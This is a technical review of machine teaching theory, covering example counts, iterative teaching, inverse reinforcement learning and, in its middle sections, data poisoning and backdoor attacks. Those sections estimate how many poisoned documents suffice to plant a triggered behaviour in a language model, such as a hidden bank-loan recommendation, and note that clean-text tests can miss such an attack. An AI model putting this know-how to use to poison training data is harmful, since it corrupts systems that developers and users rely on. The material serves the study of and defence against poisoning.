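| 1,000 to 1 against | 5 | 9 | 73 | 121 |
| 1 million to 1 against | 10 | 14 | 145 | 194 |
| 1 billion to 1 against | 15 | 19 | 218 | 266 |

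A target that the prior already favours takes few examples to teach, and may take none. Even a strong prior against the target adds few examples if the examples are good. When each example favours the target by four to one, raising the prior odds against it from a million to one to a billion to one adds only five examples. Weakening the examples has a much larger effect, because lowering that ratio from 4 to 1.1 multiplies the number needed by about 14.

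The change is also abrupt. In the million-to-one case, the learner gives the target a probability of 1.6% after seven examples, 51% after ten and 94% after twelve. Someone who tested the learner after seven examples could easily conclude that the teaching had failed.

In Zhu's simplest example, the learner must decide which of two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −¼ and the other on +¼, produced some numbers. To teach the left-hand curve, the teacher shows numbers far to the left, which are stronger evidence for it. With the spread Zhu chose, −1 favours the left-hand curve by about 2.7 to 1 and −2 by about 7.4 to 1. The best set therefore repeats the lowest number allowed as many times as necessary. If the examples take too much effort relative to the evidence they carry, the best set is empty and the learner keeps its prior.

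The formula assumes that the learner counts every example as new evidence, even an exact copy. Zhu notes that Bayesian learners typically make this assumption and that a teacher deliberately exploits it. A learner that recognised the copies would need more varied examples.

The number of examples needed also depends on the rival they must count against. If the target is Candour and the rival is the same rule with an exception for truths that embarrass the developer, an ordinary honest answer is equally probable under both, so k is 1, log k is zero and no number of such answers will separate them. If one conversation in a hundred involves an embarrassing truth and favours the target four to one, a teacher who picks conversations at random needs about 1,000 of them to provide as much evidence as ten chosen because they involve such a truth. When there are several rivals, the total usually depends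 on the one that the examples count against most weakly.

### When a stubborn prior costs more than a logarithm

The formula has a logarithm because the learner is choosing between separate hypotheses. When the learner must instead shift a continuous estimate, the number of examples needed can rise much faster as the prior gets stronger.

In another of Zhu's examples, the learner estimates how often each of three outcomes occurs, and the true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The learner's prior counts as ten earlier observations, six of the first outcome, three of the second and one of the third, so it starts out with the first and last shares roughly reversed. With no penalty on the number of examples, the best strategy is to show as many as possible in the true proportions. Zhu's software had reached 3,215 when it ran out of time. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best set has only ten: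 none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third. The teacher overshoots the true shares to compensate for the prior, as it does in ridge regression.

The two counts produce different results, however. Adding the ten examples to the ten imaginary observations gives average estimates of 30%, 25% and 45%, still far from the target. To make the averages match the target exactly, the teacher would need 50 examples, 15 of the second outcome and 35 of the third. If the prior had the weight of 100 observations instead of ten, with the same proportions, the teacher would need 500. Here the number of examples needed is proportional to the strength of the prior, as it is to λ in the support vector machine.

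The penalty in the earlier learners is a prior of this continuous kind. If the loss is the negative log of a probability, as in logistic regression, minimising loss plus penalty finds the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. With λ = 1, that prior makes weights of length 5 about 270,000 times less probable than weights of zero. Overcoming it takes 90 examples, not the handful of strong ones that the log-odds formula would suggest, because the learner can also settle anywhere between zero and the target, and the teacher has to rule out all the weights in between.

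For values, the distinction is between switching a learner from one complete character to another and adjusting how much weight it gives to, say, harm. Switching characters could take few examples even when the prior disfavors the new character, while the number of examples needed to adjust a weight would grow with the strength of the prior.

### Learners that move in small steps

So far the learner has gone straight to the best model for the whole training set. Neural networks instead learn by gradient steps, each of which moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a teacher who picks one example for each step. They defined the iterative teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples, and therefore updates, needed to bring the learner to the target.

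Each step equals the step size, η, times the slope of the loss, and for many losses the slope is at most the length of the example. Take a learner whose loss is the plain distance between score and label, with a step size of 0.01 and examples of length at most 1. Each update can move the weights by at most 0.01. The target (3, −4) is a distance of 5 from zero, so a learner that starts at zero needs at least 500 updates, however good the examples are. The training set needs only one distinct example, the situation (0.6, −0.8) with the label 5, but the learner has to process it 500 times. Similarly, a learner that takes gradient steps can need hundreds of updates to reach a target that two examples would determine for a learner that goes straight to the minimum.

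For this loss, Liu and colleagues show that a single update is enough only if the starting distance is no more than the step size times the norm of the largest allowed example. They report similar conditions for the squared loss, the logistic loss and the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

To choose an example, their teacher uses the identity

new distance² = old distance² + η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

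The distance is measured between the learner's parameters and the target. An example's difficulty is the squared length of its loss gradient, and its usefulness is how well that gradient lines up with the learner's remaining error. Difficulty matters more when the step size is large, so the teacher should then pick easy examples, but when the step size is small it should accept harder examples if their gradients line up well with the error.

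Under conditions that common losses satisfy, this teacher brings the learner within ε of the target in a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε). For example, if the learner uses squared loss with a step size of 0.01, and the best example has length 1 and is correctly labelled, each update removes 1% of the remaining distance. Because that percentage stays the same, the learner needs 459 updates to reach 1% of the original distance and 917, about twice as many, to get a hundred times closer, to 0.01%.

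The result requires examples that point in the right directions. If the teacher can only choose examples from a fixed pool and rescale them, the logarithmic rate still holds when the pool is rich enough, but the rate is slower with a poorer pool. The method also doesn't guarantee the best possible sequence, because the teacher plans only one step ahead.

The order of the examples also matters. In tests on artificial data, Liu and colleagues collected all the examples their teacher had chosen and showed them to another learner in random order. That learner converged more slowly than the one that saw them in the teacher's order. On images of handwritten digits, the teacher tended to start with easy examples and move on to difficult ones. A designer can exploit the effect of order, unlike an attacker who plants web pages.

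### When the teacher cannot see the parameters

The identity above requires the learner's current parameters. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) removed that requirement. Its teacher knows the loss and the training algorithm but cannot see the parameters. The teacher and the learner also describe each example with different features, related by an unknown linear map. The teacher may test the learner by giving it inputs and reading its answers.

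If the answers are exact numbers, such as predictions or probabilities, each one gives the teacher an equation in the unknown parameters, so d independent questions are enough to solve for all d parameters. The teacher can then teach as though the parameters were visible, and the number of teaching examples is again proportional to log(1/ε). If the map preserves lengths and angles, the teacher only needs to ask these questions once, at the start, because it can calculate every later update. Otherwise, the teacher has to test the learner before every update, but it can reuse the same questions.

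Bare verdicts are much less informative. They are the same for the weights (3, −4) and (6, −8), so the teacher must already know the length of the learner's parameter vector. Even then, the number of questions grows roughly with d² instead of d. Asking fewer questions makes the teacher's estimates less precise, and the number of teaching examples can then rise from log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε², about what Liu and colleagues give for ordinary training on random examples. They left open whether a teacher can achieve the logarithmic rate with bare verdicts and a fixed pool of examples.

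They tested the method on telling handwritten sevens from nines, with 24 features for the teacher and a different 24 for the learner. Even when the learner answered questions with only a bare verdict, the teacher did about as well as one that could see everything, and fell behind only later, as estimation errors mattered more. But their comparison left out the rounds spent on questions, so it shows that the teacher chose good examples, not that the whole procedure took few rounds. A round of exact questions needs one answer per parameter, so it is short with 24 parameters but would take 8 billion answers for a model with 8 billion, even if that model were linear.

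In a variation closer to an attacker's position, the learner also forgets, meaning that its parameters shift randomly after each update. A teacher who knows only the initial parameters then loses track of the current ones and can no longer achieve the logarithmic rate. Testing the learner regularly restores that rate. An attacker whose examples are mixed with other people's training data faces similar shifts but usually can't test the model during training.

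### Kernel methods and neural networks

Kernel methods extend linear learners to curved boundaries by transforming the input into a larger set of features and fitting a linear model to those. A polynomial kernel of degree 3, for example, replaces the inputs with all products of three of them, which gives 220 products for 10 inputs and 171,700 for 100.

Kumar and colleagues show that without a penalty, the teaching dimension grows with the number of these products. Their proof requires the target to have enough suitable examples lying on its boundary. The Gaussian kernel, a popular choice that compares inputs by their distance, corresponds to infinitely many features, and no finite training set can teach it an exact target. If the teacher accepts an error of ε, the count becomes finite under certain assumptions about the data, with a bound of

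d^O(log²(1/ε))

where d is the number of inputs. The O in the exponent hides a constant, so the formula describes how the count grows and does not give an actual number of examples.

Adding a penalty can reduce the number of examples a kernel learner needs, as it does for linear learners. *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a penalty strictly reduces the teaching dimension for linear and polynomial kernels. For the Gaussian kernel, exact teaching still requires infinitely many examples, but the number needed for approximate teaching can fall exponentially.

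Unlike a kernel method, a neural network changes its features during training. The closest test in this line of work is in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, where Liu and colleagues used networks that classify small photographs. They first trained three networks, with 6, 9 and 12 convolutional layers, then used the final layers of the larger two as targets for teaching the smallest. The teachers sped up learning, even though there may be no exact map between the networks' features. The experiment supports the method beyond the conditions of its proofs, but the teachers taught only the final layers, and the network learned its features by ordinary training.

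### What reaches language models only by analogy

The exact counts above do not apply to large language models. The formula ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ requires a linear model, a known penalty and training that reaches a unique minimum. A language model is nonlinear, fine-tuning normally stops well before any minimum, and many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A fine-tuned model often stays close to its starting point because the updates are few and small, not because of an explicit penalty on distance. The theory suggests that behaviour close to what the model already does should take fewer examples to teach, but it gives no way to measure that closeness.

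The log-odds formula has a similar gap, because it depends on the learner's prior odds, which nobody can read off a language model. If pretraining leaves a model with ready-made personas, as some fine-tuning experiments suggest, a teacher might only need to raise the odds of one of them, and a few strong examples could change a lot of behaviour at once. Counting the examples needed does not reveal the persona's prior odds. If ten examples bring it to even odds, the prior could have been a million to one against, with each example multiplying the odds by four, or about a thousand to one against, with each example doubling them. A better test would track behaviour as the examples accumulate. If each example carries the same evidence, the log of the odds should rise in a straight line.

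The limit on what one update can do carries over more directly to language models, because they also learn by gradient steps of restricted size. Even the best-chosen document can move the parameters only a limited distance in one update. The logarithmic rate does not carry over, because its proof assumes a teacher who can work out the best next example and a linear model with a convex loss, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The black-box results also assume that a linear map connects the teacher's description of an example to the learner's, and neither an attacker nor a designer has such a map for a language model.

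## Poisoning as teaching against data already there

A teacher who writes the whole training set has to overcome only the learner's prior. An attacker who poisons somebody else's dataset also has to overcome whatever the clean examples teach. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treated this attacker as a teacher who starts with a dataset D₀ and turns it into an altered version D. The attacker's problem is to

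choose D to minimise risk(θ_D) + effort(D, D₀)

where θ_D is the θ that minimises loss(D, θ)

The risk is the same as in ordinary teaching, but the teaching cost is now the attacker's effort, measured by how much of the original data the attacker has changed. The second line is the learner's own training, so the problem has one optimisation inside another. Such two-level problems are NP-hard in general.

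Mei and Zhu reduce the two levels to one for learners with a convex loss. Such a loss has zero slope only at its minimum, so the attacker can replace the training step with an equation that sets the slope to zero. (For learners with constraints, the attacker uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions instead.) The attacker can also use that equation to calculate how the model will shift when one entry in the data changes. If the learner fits an average to N numbers, for example, the deviations from the average must sum to zero, so raising one number by 1 raises the average by 1/N. The attacker nudges the data in the direction that lowers risk plus effort fastest, retrains the model, and repeats. The method assumes the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely. It handles only continuous changes, so it cannot flip a label from positive to negative.

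Their simplest example uses a record of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 figures falls by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants a flat line and may alter any of the figures.

The best attack depends on how one measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack by Mei and Zhu's formula takes 5 days off the figure for 1900, adds 5 days to the figure for 2000, and changes the years in between by proportionally less. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack adds about 172 days to the last year and leaves the other 100 years unchanged. The second attack alters only one example and fewer days in total, 172 against 255, but it adds nearly half a year of ice to a single winter, which anyone who plotted the data would notice. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts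 defend against attacks by checking the entries that an attacker would gain most from altering.

They also attacked two classifiers by changing the features of existing examples. In a set of 1,600 wines, the attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only thing that mattered for quality. In a set of 4,601 emails, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attacks took 28% less effort on the wines and 41% less on the emails than simpler attacks that reached the same targets.

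### The price of outweighing clean examples

The log-odds formula needs one more term to cover an attacker of this kind. Suppose the target has a single rival, the behaviour that the clean data would otherwise produce, and the attacker wants to bring the two to even odds. There are N clean examples, and each gives on average c units of evidence against the target. (The earlier formula used c for the final odds, which are now 1.) Then

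required poison = (log prior odds + N·c) / evidence per poisoned example

With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. A clean example that gives 0.01 nats of evidence against the target is about 1% more probable under the rival than under the target. The table gives the number of poisoned examples needed when the prior odds against the target are a million to one (13.8 nats) and each poisoned example favours it four to one (1.39 nats).

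| Clean examples | c = 0 | c = 0.0001 nats | c = 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 18 | 732 |
| 10 million | 10 | 732 | 72,145 |

The attacker needs 10 poisoned examples, regardless of the dataset's size, when the clean examples carry no evidence. If each clean example carries 0.01 nats of evidence, the number needed eventually grows in proportion to the dataset, at about 0.72% of the number of clean examples.

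Adding a behaviour that the clean data don't cover should take a constant number of examples, while overturning what the learner gets from the clean data should take a number proportional to the size of the dataset. The near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors fit the first case. The middle column shows why the two cases can be hard to tell apart. An experimenter who went from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples would see the count rise only from 11 to 18, and could easily mistake it for a constant.

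These figures are illustrative and rest on strong assumptions. As in the original formula, the learner considers only two hypotheses and counts every example, even a copy, as fresh evidence. The average evidence per clean example must also stay constant as the dataset grows. None of this is quite true of a language model, so the formula can suggest how counts should scale but can't predict the counts themselves.

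It also suggests that a trigger can reduce the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, as well as hide the planted behaviour. Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to recommend one bank's loans. If the assistant is meant to do this in every conversation, all the ordinary financial advice in the training data counts against the target. If it is meant to do this only after an odd phrase, clean text without the phrase is equally probable under the target and the rival, so c is zero except where the phrase occurs. Suppose the phrase occurs in one clean document in 100,000, and each such document favours ordinary behaviour four to one. A corpus of 100 million documents then contains 1,000 of them, so the attacker needs 1,010 poisoned documents, one to cancel each clean use and ten to overcome the prior. If the phrase never occurred in clean documents, ten would be enough. The learner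 might find a rule with an odd exception less plausible to begin with, but even prior odds of a billion to one against it would raise the count only from 10 to 15.

Clean data can also push the learner slightly towards the target, as in some experiments where clean examples strengthened the poison. In that case c is negative and the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples.

The formula also applies to a designer who mixes documents about a value into pretraining. If ordinary text neither supports nor contradicts the value, a fixed number of documents should be enough to teach it, however large the corpus is. If the value goes against the way most people write, the documents would need to make up a fixed share of the corpus.

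### Proofs for simpler learners

Learners that minimise a loss show a similar divide. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which parameters an attacker can bring about by adding data to a clean dataset. At the target parameters, the pull of the poisoned examples must exactly cancel the pull of the clean ones. In logistic regression, a single example can contribute at most about 0.2785 to this balance, the same limit that set the number of examples in ordinary teaching. The smallest workable ratio of poisoned to clean examples is therefore

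average pull of a clean example against the target / 0.2785

If that average is 0.01, the ratio is 3.6%, or about 3,600 poisoned examples for 100,000 clean ones. Below the threshold, no poisoned set can produce the target. If the clean examples would push the weights further in the target's direction, any share of poisoned examples is enough.

Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because an example's influence on the fit grows without limit as its error grows. This is why changing the record for one winter could flatten the trend line fitted to a century of lake ice data.

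A limit on what each example can contribute would help explain why poisoning has often done little to lower a model's overall accuracy. Lu and colleagues cite an attack that added 3% poisoned data and lowered a small image network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 percentage points. Changing the network's parameters directly, by a smaller relative amount, lowered it by 24.78 points. The threshold applies to one exact setting of the parameters, but an attacker usually cares only about the model's behaviour, which many settings might produce. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses the same threshold to estimate how much poison an attacker would need to change a model's answer to one particular input.

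Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied cases where the clean data are silent. They define a learner's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which it could attach any labels at all without changing its answers on ordinary data. A learner with no such capacity leaves an attacker no room for a backdoor. If the clean inputs never use some feature, the attacker can make that feature the trigger, and a sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

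(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. But a constant number can still be a large one. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the order of magnitude is 10,000 examples, since the guarantee has to hold for any rule in the class that fits all the data.

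A single example is enough if the attacker can make it as strong as necessary. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for an attacker who knows some general facts about the data and the training but none of the individual examples. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example needs a length r of more than

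½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length any of them can have, and C is the weight of the training loss relative to the penalty. The overlap τ limits how closely any clean example lines up with the direction of the poison.

With R and C both set to 1 and no overlap, a length just over 1 is enough for any number of clean examples. With an overlap of 0.01, the required length is about 10 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 100,000. As in the log-odds formula, it matters whether the clean data oppose the poison or have no bearing on it, but here the attacker overcomes opposition with a stronger example instead of more examples. This is harder to do with a language model, because developers usually cap the size of each update, so the attacker would have to supply more examples. Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a filter would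 catch such an extreme example.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the harder a task is to learn from clean data, the fewer poisoned examples even the best defence can tolerate. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples, they put the limit on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For a task that takes 100 clean examples, the limit would be roughly 1,000 poisoned examples out of 100,000, up to a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open.

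The formal version of the conjecture concerns one input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner answers that input correctly with a given probability. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may both insert and remove examples. The conjecture is that whatever learner the defender picks, an attacker who changes an average of about N/n of the N training examples can reduce the learner's accuracy on that input to chance. The intuition is that if one example in n is bad, a random sample just large enough to learn from will typically contain some poison.

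Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three kinds of task:

- Matching k known clusters of inputs to k labels, where n is of order k.
- Memorising unrelated labels for m inputs, where n is of order m.
- Telling apart k classes whose examples form round, bell-shaped clouds, where n grows with k and with how close together the nearest clouds are.

For other tasks it remains a conjecture, but they also prove two general theorems that point the same way. When two possibilities are harder to distinguish, an attacker can alter less of the data to pass one off as the other. Suppose two possible versions of the truth generate data so similar that no event's probability differs between them by more than one percentage point. To give a particular verdict 90 percentage points more often under one than under the other, a learner needs at least 90 examples. An attacker who alters an average of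 1% of the dataset can make data from one indistinguishable from data from the other.

The memorisation task connects the conjecture to the log-odds formula. With m equally common inputs, each appears N/m times in the data, so the attacker has to change about N/m examples to target one input. Similarly, cancelling the 1,000 clean uses of a trigger phrase takes about 1,000 poisoned examples. The conjecture gives an upper limit on how much poisoning a defence can tolerate, and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned examples.

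A known defence comes within a constant factor of the limit if its component models learn efficiently enough. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote, so one inserted example can affect only one model's vote. If 250 models vote and the right answer wins by 80% to 20%, the vote can withstand about 75 insertions. Wang and colleagues reduced the data each component model needed by training it on automatically varied copies of the images. This doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could provably withstand on a standard set of small photographs, and more than tripled it on traffic signs. Splitting a pretraining corpus among 250 language models would hardly be practical.

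*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves something close to the conjecture for learners in general. If an attacker replaces a share η of the training set to spoil the answer to one input, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is again the VC dimension. To keep the error below ε, the poisoned share must therefore be at most of order ε/d. Learning to that accuracy takes about n = d/ε random examples, so the tolerable share is again roughly 1/n. The result assumes that some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, and its lower bound is for an unfavourable distribution of inputs. For noisy clean labels, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that the extra error is of order √(dη) with randomised learners. With a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1% poison, that is about 10% instead of 1%.

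These results suggest that overturning a value should take many poisoned examples if the model can learn it from a few clean ones, and far fewer if the model can learn it only from a great many subtle cases, even when the clean data are just as plentiful.

### How overall damage grows with the poisoned share

An attacker may also make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how a language model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share p of its training data rises. They measured the decline as the relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, compared with a model with the same architecture and training schedule but no poisoned data.

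For smooth learners, they prove that the damage generally grows with the square of p when p is small. The poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to p. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, a small move raises the clean loss by an amount proportional to the square of that distance.

For example, suppose a learner has one parameter θ. Its clean loss is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and its poisoned loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. If a fraction p of the training data is poisoned, the weighted average of the two losses is lowest at θ = p, where the clean loss is ½p². With 1% poison, the clean loss rises by 0.00005. With 2%, it rises by 0.0002, four times as much.

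Halder and colleagues worked out this proof after their own pretraining runs had shown a different pattern. They had trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on English web text, with token budgets of 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion. Their poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger, an unusual character repeated ten times, and the assistant replied with random gibberish or in French. The damage on clean text roughly followed a power law,

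damage ≈ C × pᵃ

but the exponent a was not a whole number. It changed during training and, at the end of the planned token budget, was higher for larger models. In the smaller models it began near 1 and fell towards 0, while in the larger ones it began near 1 and rose. The difference matters when extrapolating to small doses. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage a hundredfold if the exponent were 2, but only about sixteenfold if it were 1.2.

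Since their proof rules out fractional exponents for smooth learners, they looked for something that was not smooth. Their explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples with a large influence, and that training in effect cuts off some of this influence. They solved exactly a simplified regression model in which each example affects only one parameter. When each parameter has only a few clean examples, poisoned examples affect few parameters but dominate those they reach. When clean examples are ample, they dilute the poison everywhere. The two cases have different exponents, which are 0.5 and 1 for one choice of how common the influential examples are.

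Halder and colleagues call their link to language models a modelling hypothesis. They propose that limited training time has a similar effect, because it leaves the model not fully trained in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They found the pattern of curvature they needed in a model with 168 million parameters. However, they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the power law may not hold for very small shares.

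Although the poisoned chats contained a trigger, the power laws describe only performance on clean text, where a backdoor is meant to have no effect, so their exponents do not show how much poison it takes to plant a goal. In the one-parameter learner, 1% poison raises the clean loss by 0.00005 and lowers the loss on the poisoned examples by 0.00995, about 200 times as much. At small doses, the attacker's progress is proportional to the poisoned share, while the damage to clean performance is proportional to the square of that share, so a test on clean text could easily miss an attack that was well under way.

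## Teaching a reward function through demonstrations

In the teaching problems so far, each example gave the learner the right answer for one input. A designer who wants to instill a value may prefer to teach what the right answers have in common. In reinforcement learning, this is usually expressed as a reward function, which assigns each situation a number, and the agent works out how to reach situations with high numbers. A teacher can convey a reward function by demonstrating good behaviour and letting the learner infer the purpose of that behaviour.

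The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for an optimal policy given the rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for rewards that would make it optimal.

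### Why the target is a class of rewards

Behaviour never determines the reward function uniquely. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

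A teacher therefore cannot use demonstrations to teach one exact reward function. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) instead accept any reward function in what they call the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, which is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The teacher's problem is to get the learner to a reward function in this class with as few demonstrations as possible.

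They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, so that the learner only has to find the weights w. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and follows the teacher's policy from then on. A teacher who takes action a when action b was available shows that

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This inequality rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, leaving a half-space. The weights consistent with several demonstrations form the intersection of their half-spaces, which is a version space for rewards.

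In their example, an agent moves around a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey, and the other cells are white. The teacher goes to the top left cell but avoids the grey one, even when starting from the top right, where the detour takes four moves instead of two. With γ = 0.9, the teacher's whole policy comes down to two constraints:

white ≤ 0

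grey ≤ 2.539 × white

The first holds because an agent that gained from white cells would put off finishing. The second comes from comparing the two routes from the top right. The detour passes through three white cells where the direct route passes through the grey one. After discounting, those three cells carry a total penalty of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times that of a single white cell, so the grey cell's penalty must be at least that large.

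A single demonstration that starts in the top right establishes both constraints. A demonstration of the same optimal policy that starts in the bottom middle is much less informative, because the routes through the grey cell and around it are equally long from there. Going around shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could still be equally bad.

### The fewest demonstrations as a set-cover problem

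Each demonstration covers some of the half-spaces that define the class, and the teacher needs the smallest set that covers them all. This is the set-cover problem again, with half-spaces in place of rival rules. Brown and Niekum's algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the features it can expect to collect from each state.
2. List the half-spaces that define the policy's equivalence class.
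3. Remove the redundant ones, which the others already imply, by linear programming.
4. Generate a candidate demonstration from each possible starting state and note which half-spaces it covers.
5. Pick the candidate that covers the most uncovered half-spaces, and repeat until none are left.

They describe the result as within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best. That is the standard guarantee for how much a fixed number of demonstrations covers. For the number needed to cover everything, the greedy method has only the weaker logarithmic guarantee that also applies to ordinary teaching sets.

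Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features. They counted a state paired with the right action there as one demonstration. They compared the algorithm with randomly chosen demonstrations and with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes. That method picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining weights, which it estimates by random sampling.

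| Method | Average number of pairs | Wrong actions after learning | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Set cover, redundant half-spaces kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |

About 17 well-chosen pairs taught the learner a policy for all 81 cells, while a learner that only copied the teacher would have needed to see every cell. The same number of random pairs did much worse. The volume method used even fewer pairs but stopped too early. If a teacher shows two equally good actions in one state, the learner's weights must lie on a boundary, which has no volume, so the method stops as if nothing were left to teach.

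Fewer demonstrations might be enough for a learner that knows it is being taught. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports two experiments in which people acted differently when teaching a task than when just doing it, and even standard inverse reinforcement learning benefited from the teaching demonstrations. Brown and Niekum built a learner that also takes into account whether a good teacher would have chosen these demonstrations for a given reward. In one example, a short walk along a row of coloured cells was consistent with several policies, and a standard learner rated them all equally likely. Their learner favoured one, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a longer walk. This is the same kind of inference as in recursive teaching, and it fails in the same way if the demonstrator was not trying to teach.

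### When the learner allows for mistakes

The half-spaces apply to a learner that assumes its demonstrator is perfect, and such a learner is easy to poison. Suppose an attacker adds one demonstration in the six-cell grid, starting at the top right and going straight through the grey cell. It implies that the penalty for grey is at most 2.539 times the penalty for white, while the teacher's demonstration implies that it is at least that much. The only weights that fit both demonstrations make the two routes equally good, so one poisoned example is enough to leave the learner indifferent between them.

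Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes. It assumes that the demonstrator takes an action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the total reward the action can be expected to bring and α measures how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose there are two actions and two possible reward functions. The target makes the demonstrated action better by d, and the rival makes the other action better by d. One demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the target by

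k = e^(αd)

We can use this k in the earlier log-odds formula. If α is 1 and the prior odds against the target are a million to one, reaching even odds takes 7 demonstrations of a choice where d is 2, but 139 where d is 0.1. A teacher, helpful or hostile, can therefore use fewer demonstrations by choosing ones with a lot at stake.

### Two state-action pairs that convey a reward

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with five states and two actions, a and b. From state 1, a leads to state 2 and b to state 3. From state 2, a leads to state 4 and b to state 5. An agent that reaches state 3, 4 or 5 stays there and receives a reward of 1, 0 or 2 per step, respectively. States 1 and 2 give no reward.

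With γ = 0.9, staying in state 5 forever is worth 20 and staying in state 3 forever is worth 10. In state 1, action a leads to state 5 in two steps and is worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2, while b is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and the choice of action doesn't matter in the other states. The smallest demonstration therefore has two state-action pairs, (1, a) and (2, b).

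The reward that the learner infers from them looks nothing like the target. Lopes and Melo's learner makes every state as valuable as it can, subject to a cap on rewards and to the demonstrated actions being better than the alternatives by a set margin. If the cap and the margin are both 1, it arrives at these rewards:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
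| Target reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both reward functions lead to the same choices, so the teaching succeeded by Brown and Niekum's standard. But the learner now values states 3 and 4 equally and ranks both below state 1, which the teacher considers worthless.

### Learners with different abilities

Lopes and Melo then introduce a second learner, for whom action a in state 1 works only some of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. If a works 5% of the time, trying it until it succeeds is worth about 5.6, less than the 9 from going straight to state 3. The second learner should therefore take b in state 1. By the definitions above, the better choice switches when a's success rate passes (1 − γ)/γ, or about 11%. (The threshold Lopes and Melo print comes to about 14%, because it leaves out one step of discounting for b.)

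No single demonstration teaches both learners. The pair (1, a) misleads the second, the pair (1, b) misleads the first, and omitting state 1 leaves both indifferent there. Lopes and Melo prove that one demonstration can teach both learners only if the target reward gives them the same optimal policy. Different discount factors can have the same effect as different abilities. A learner with γ = 0.01 gives little weight to state 5 because it is two steps away, so it should settle for state 3.

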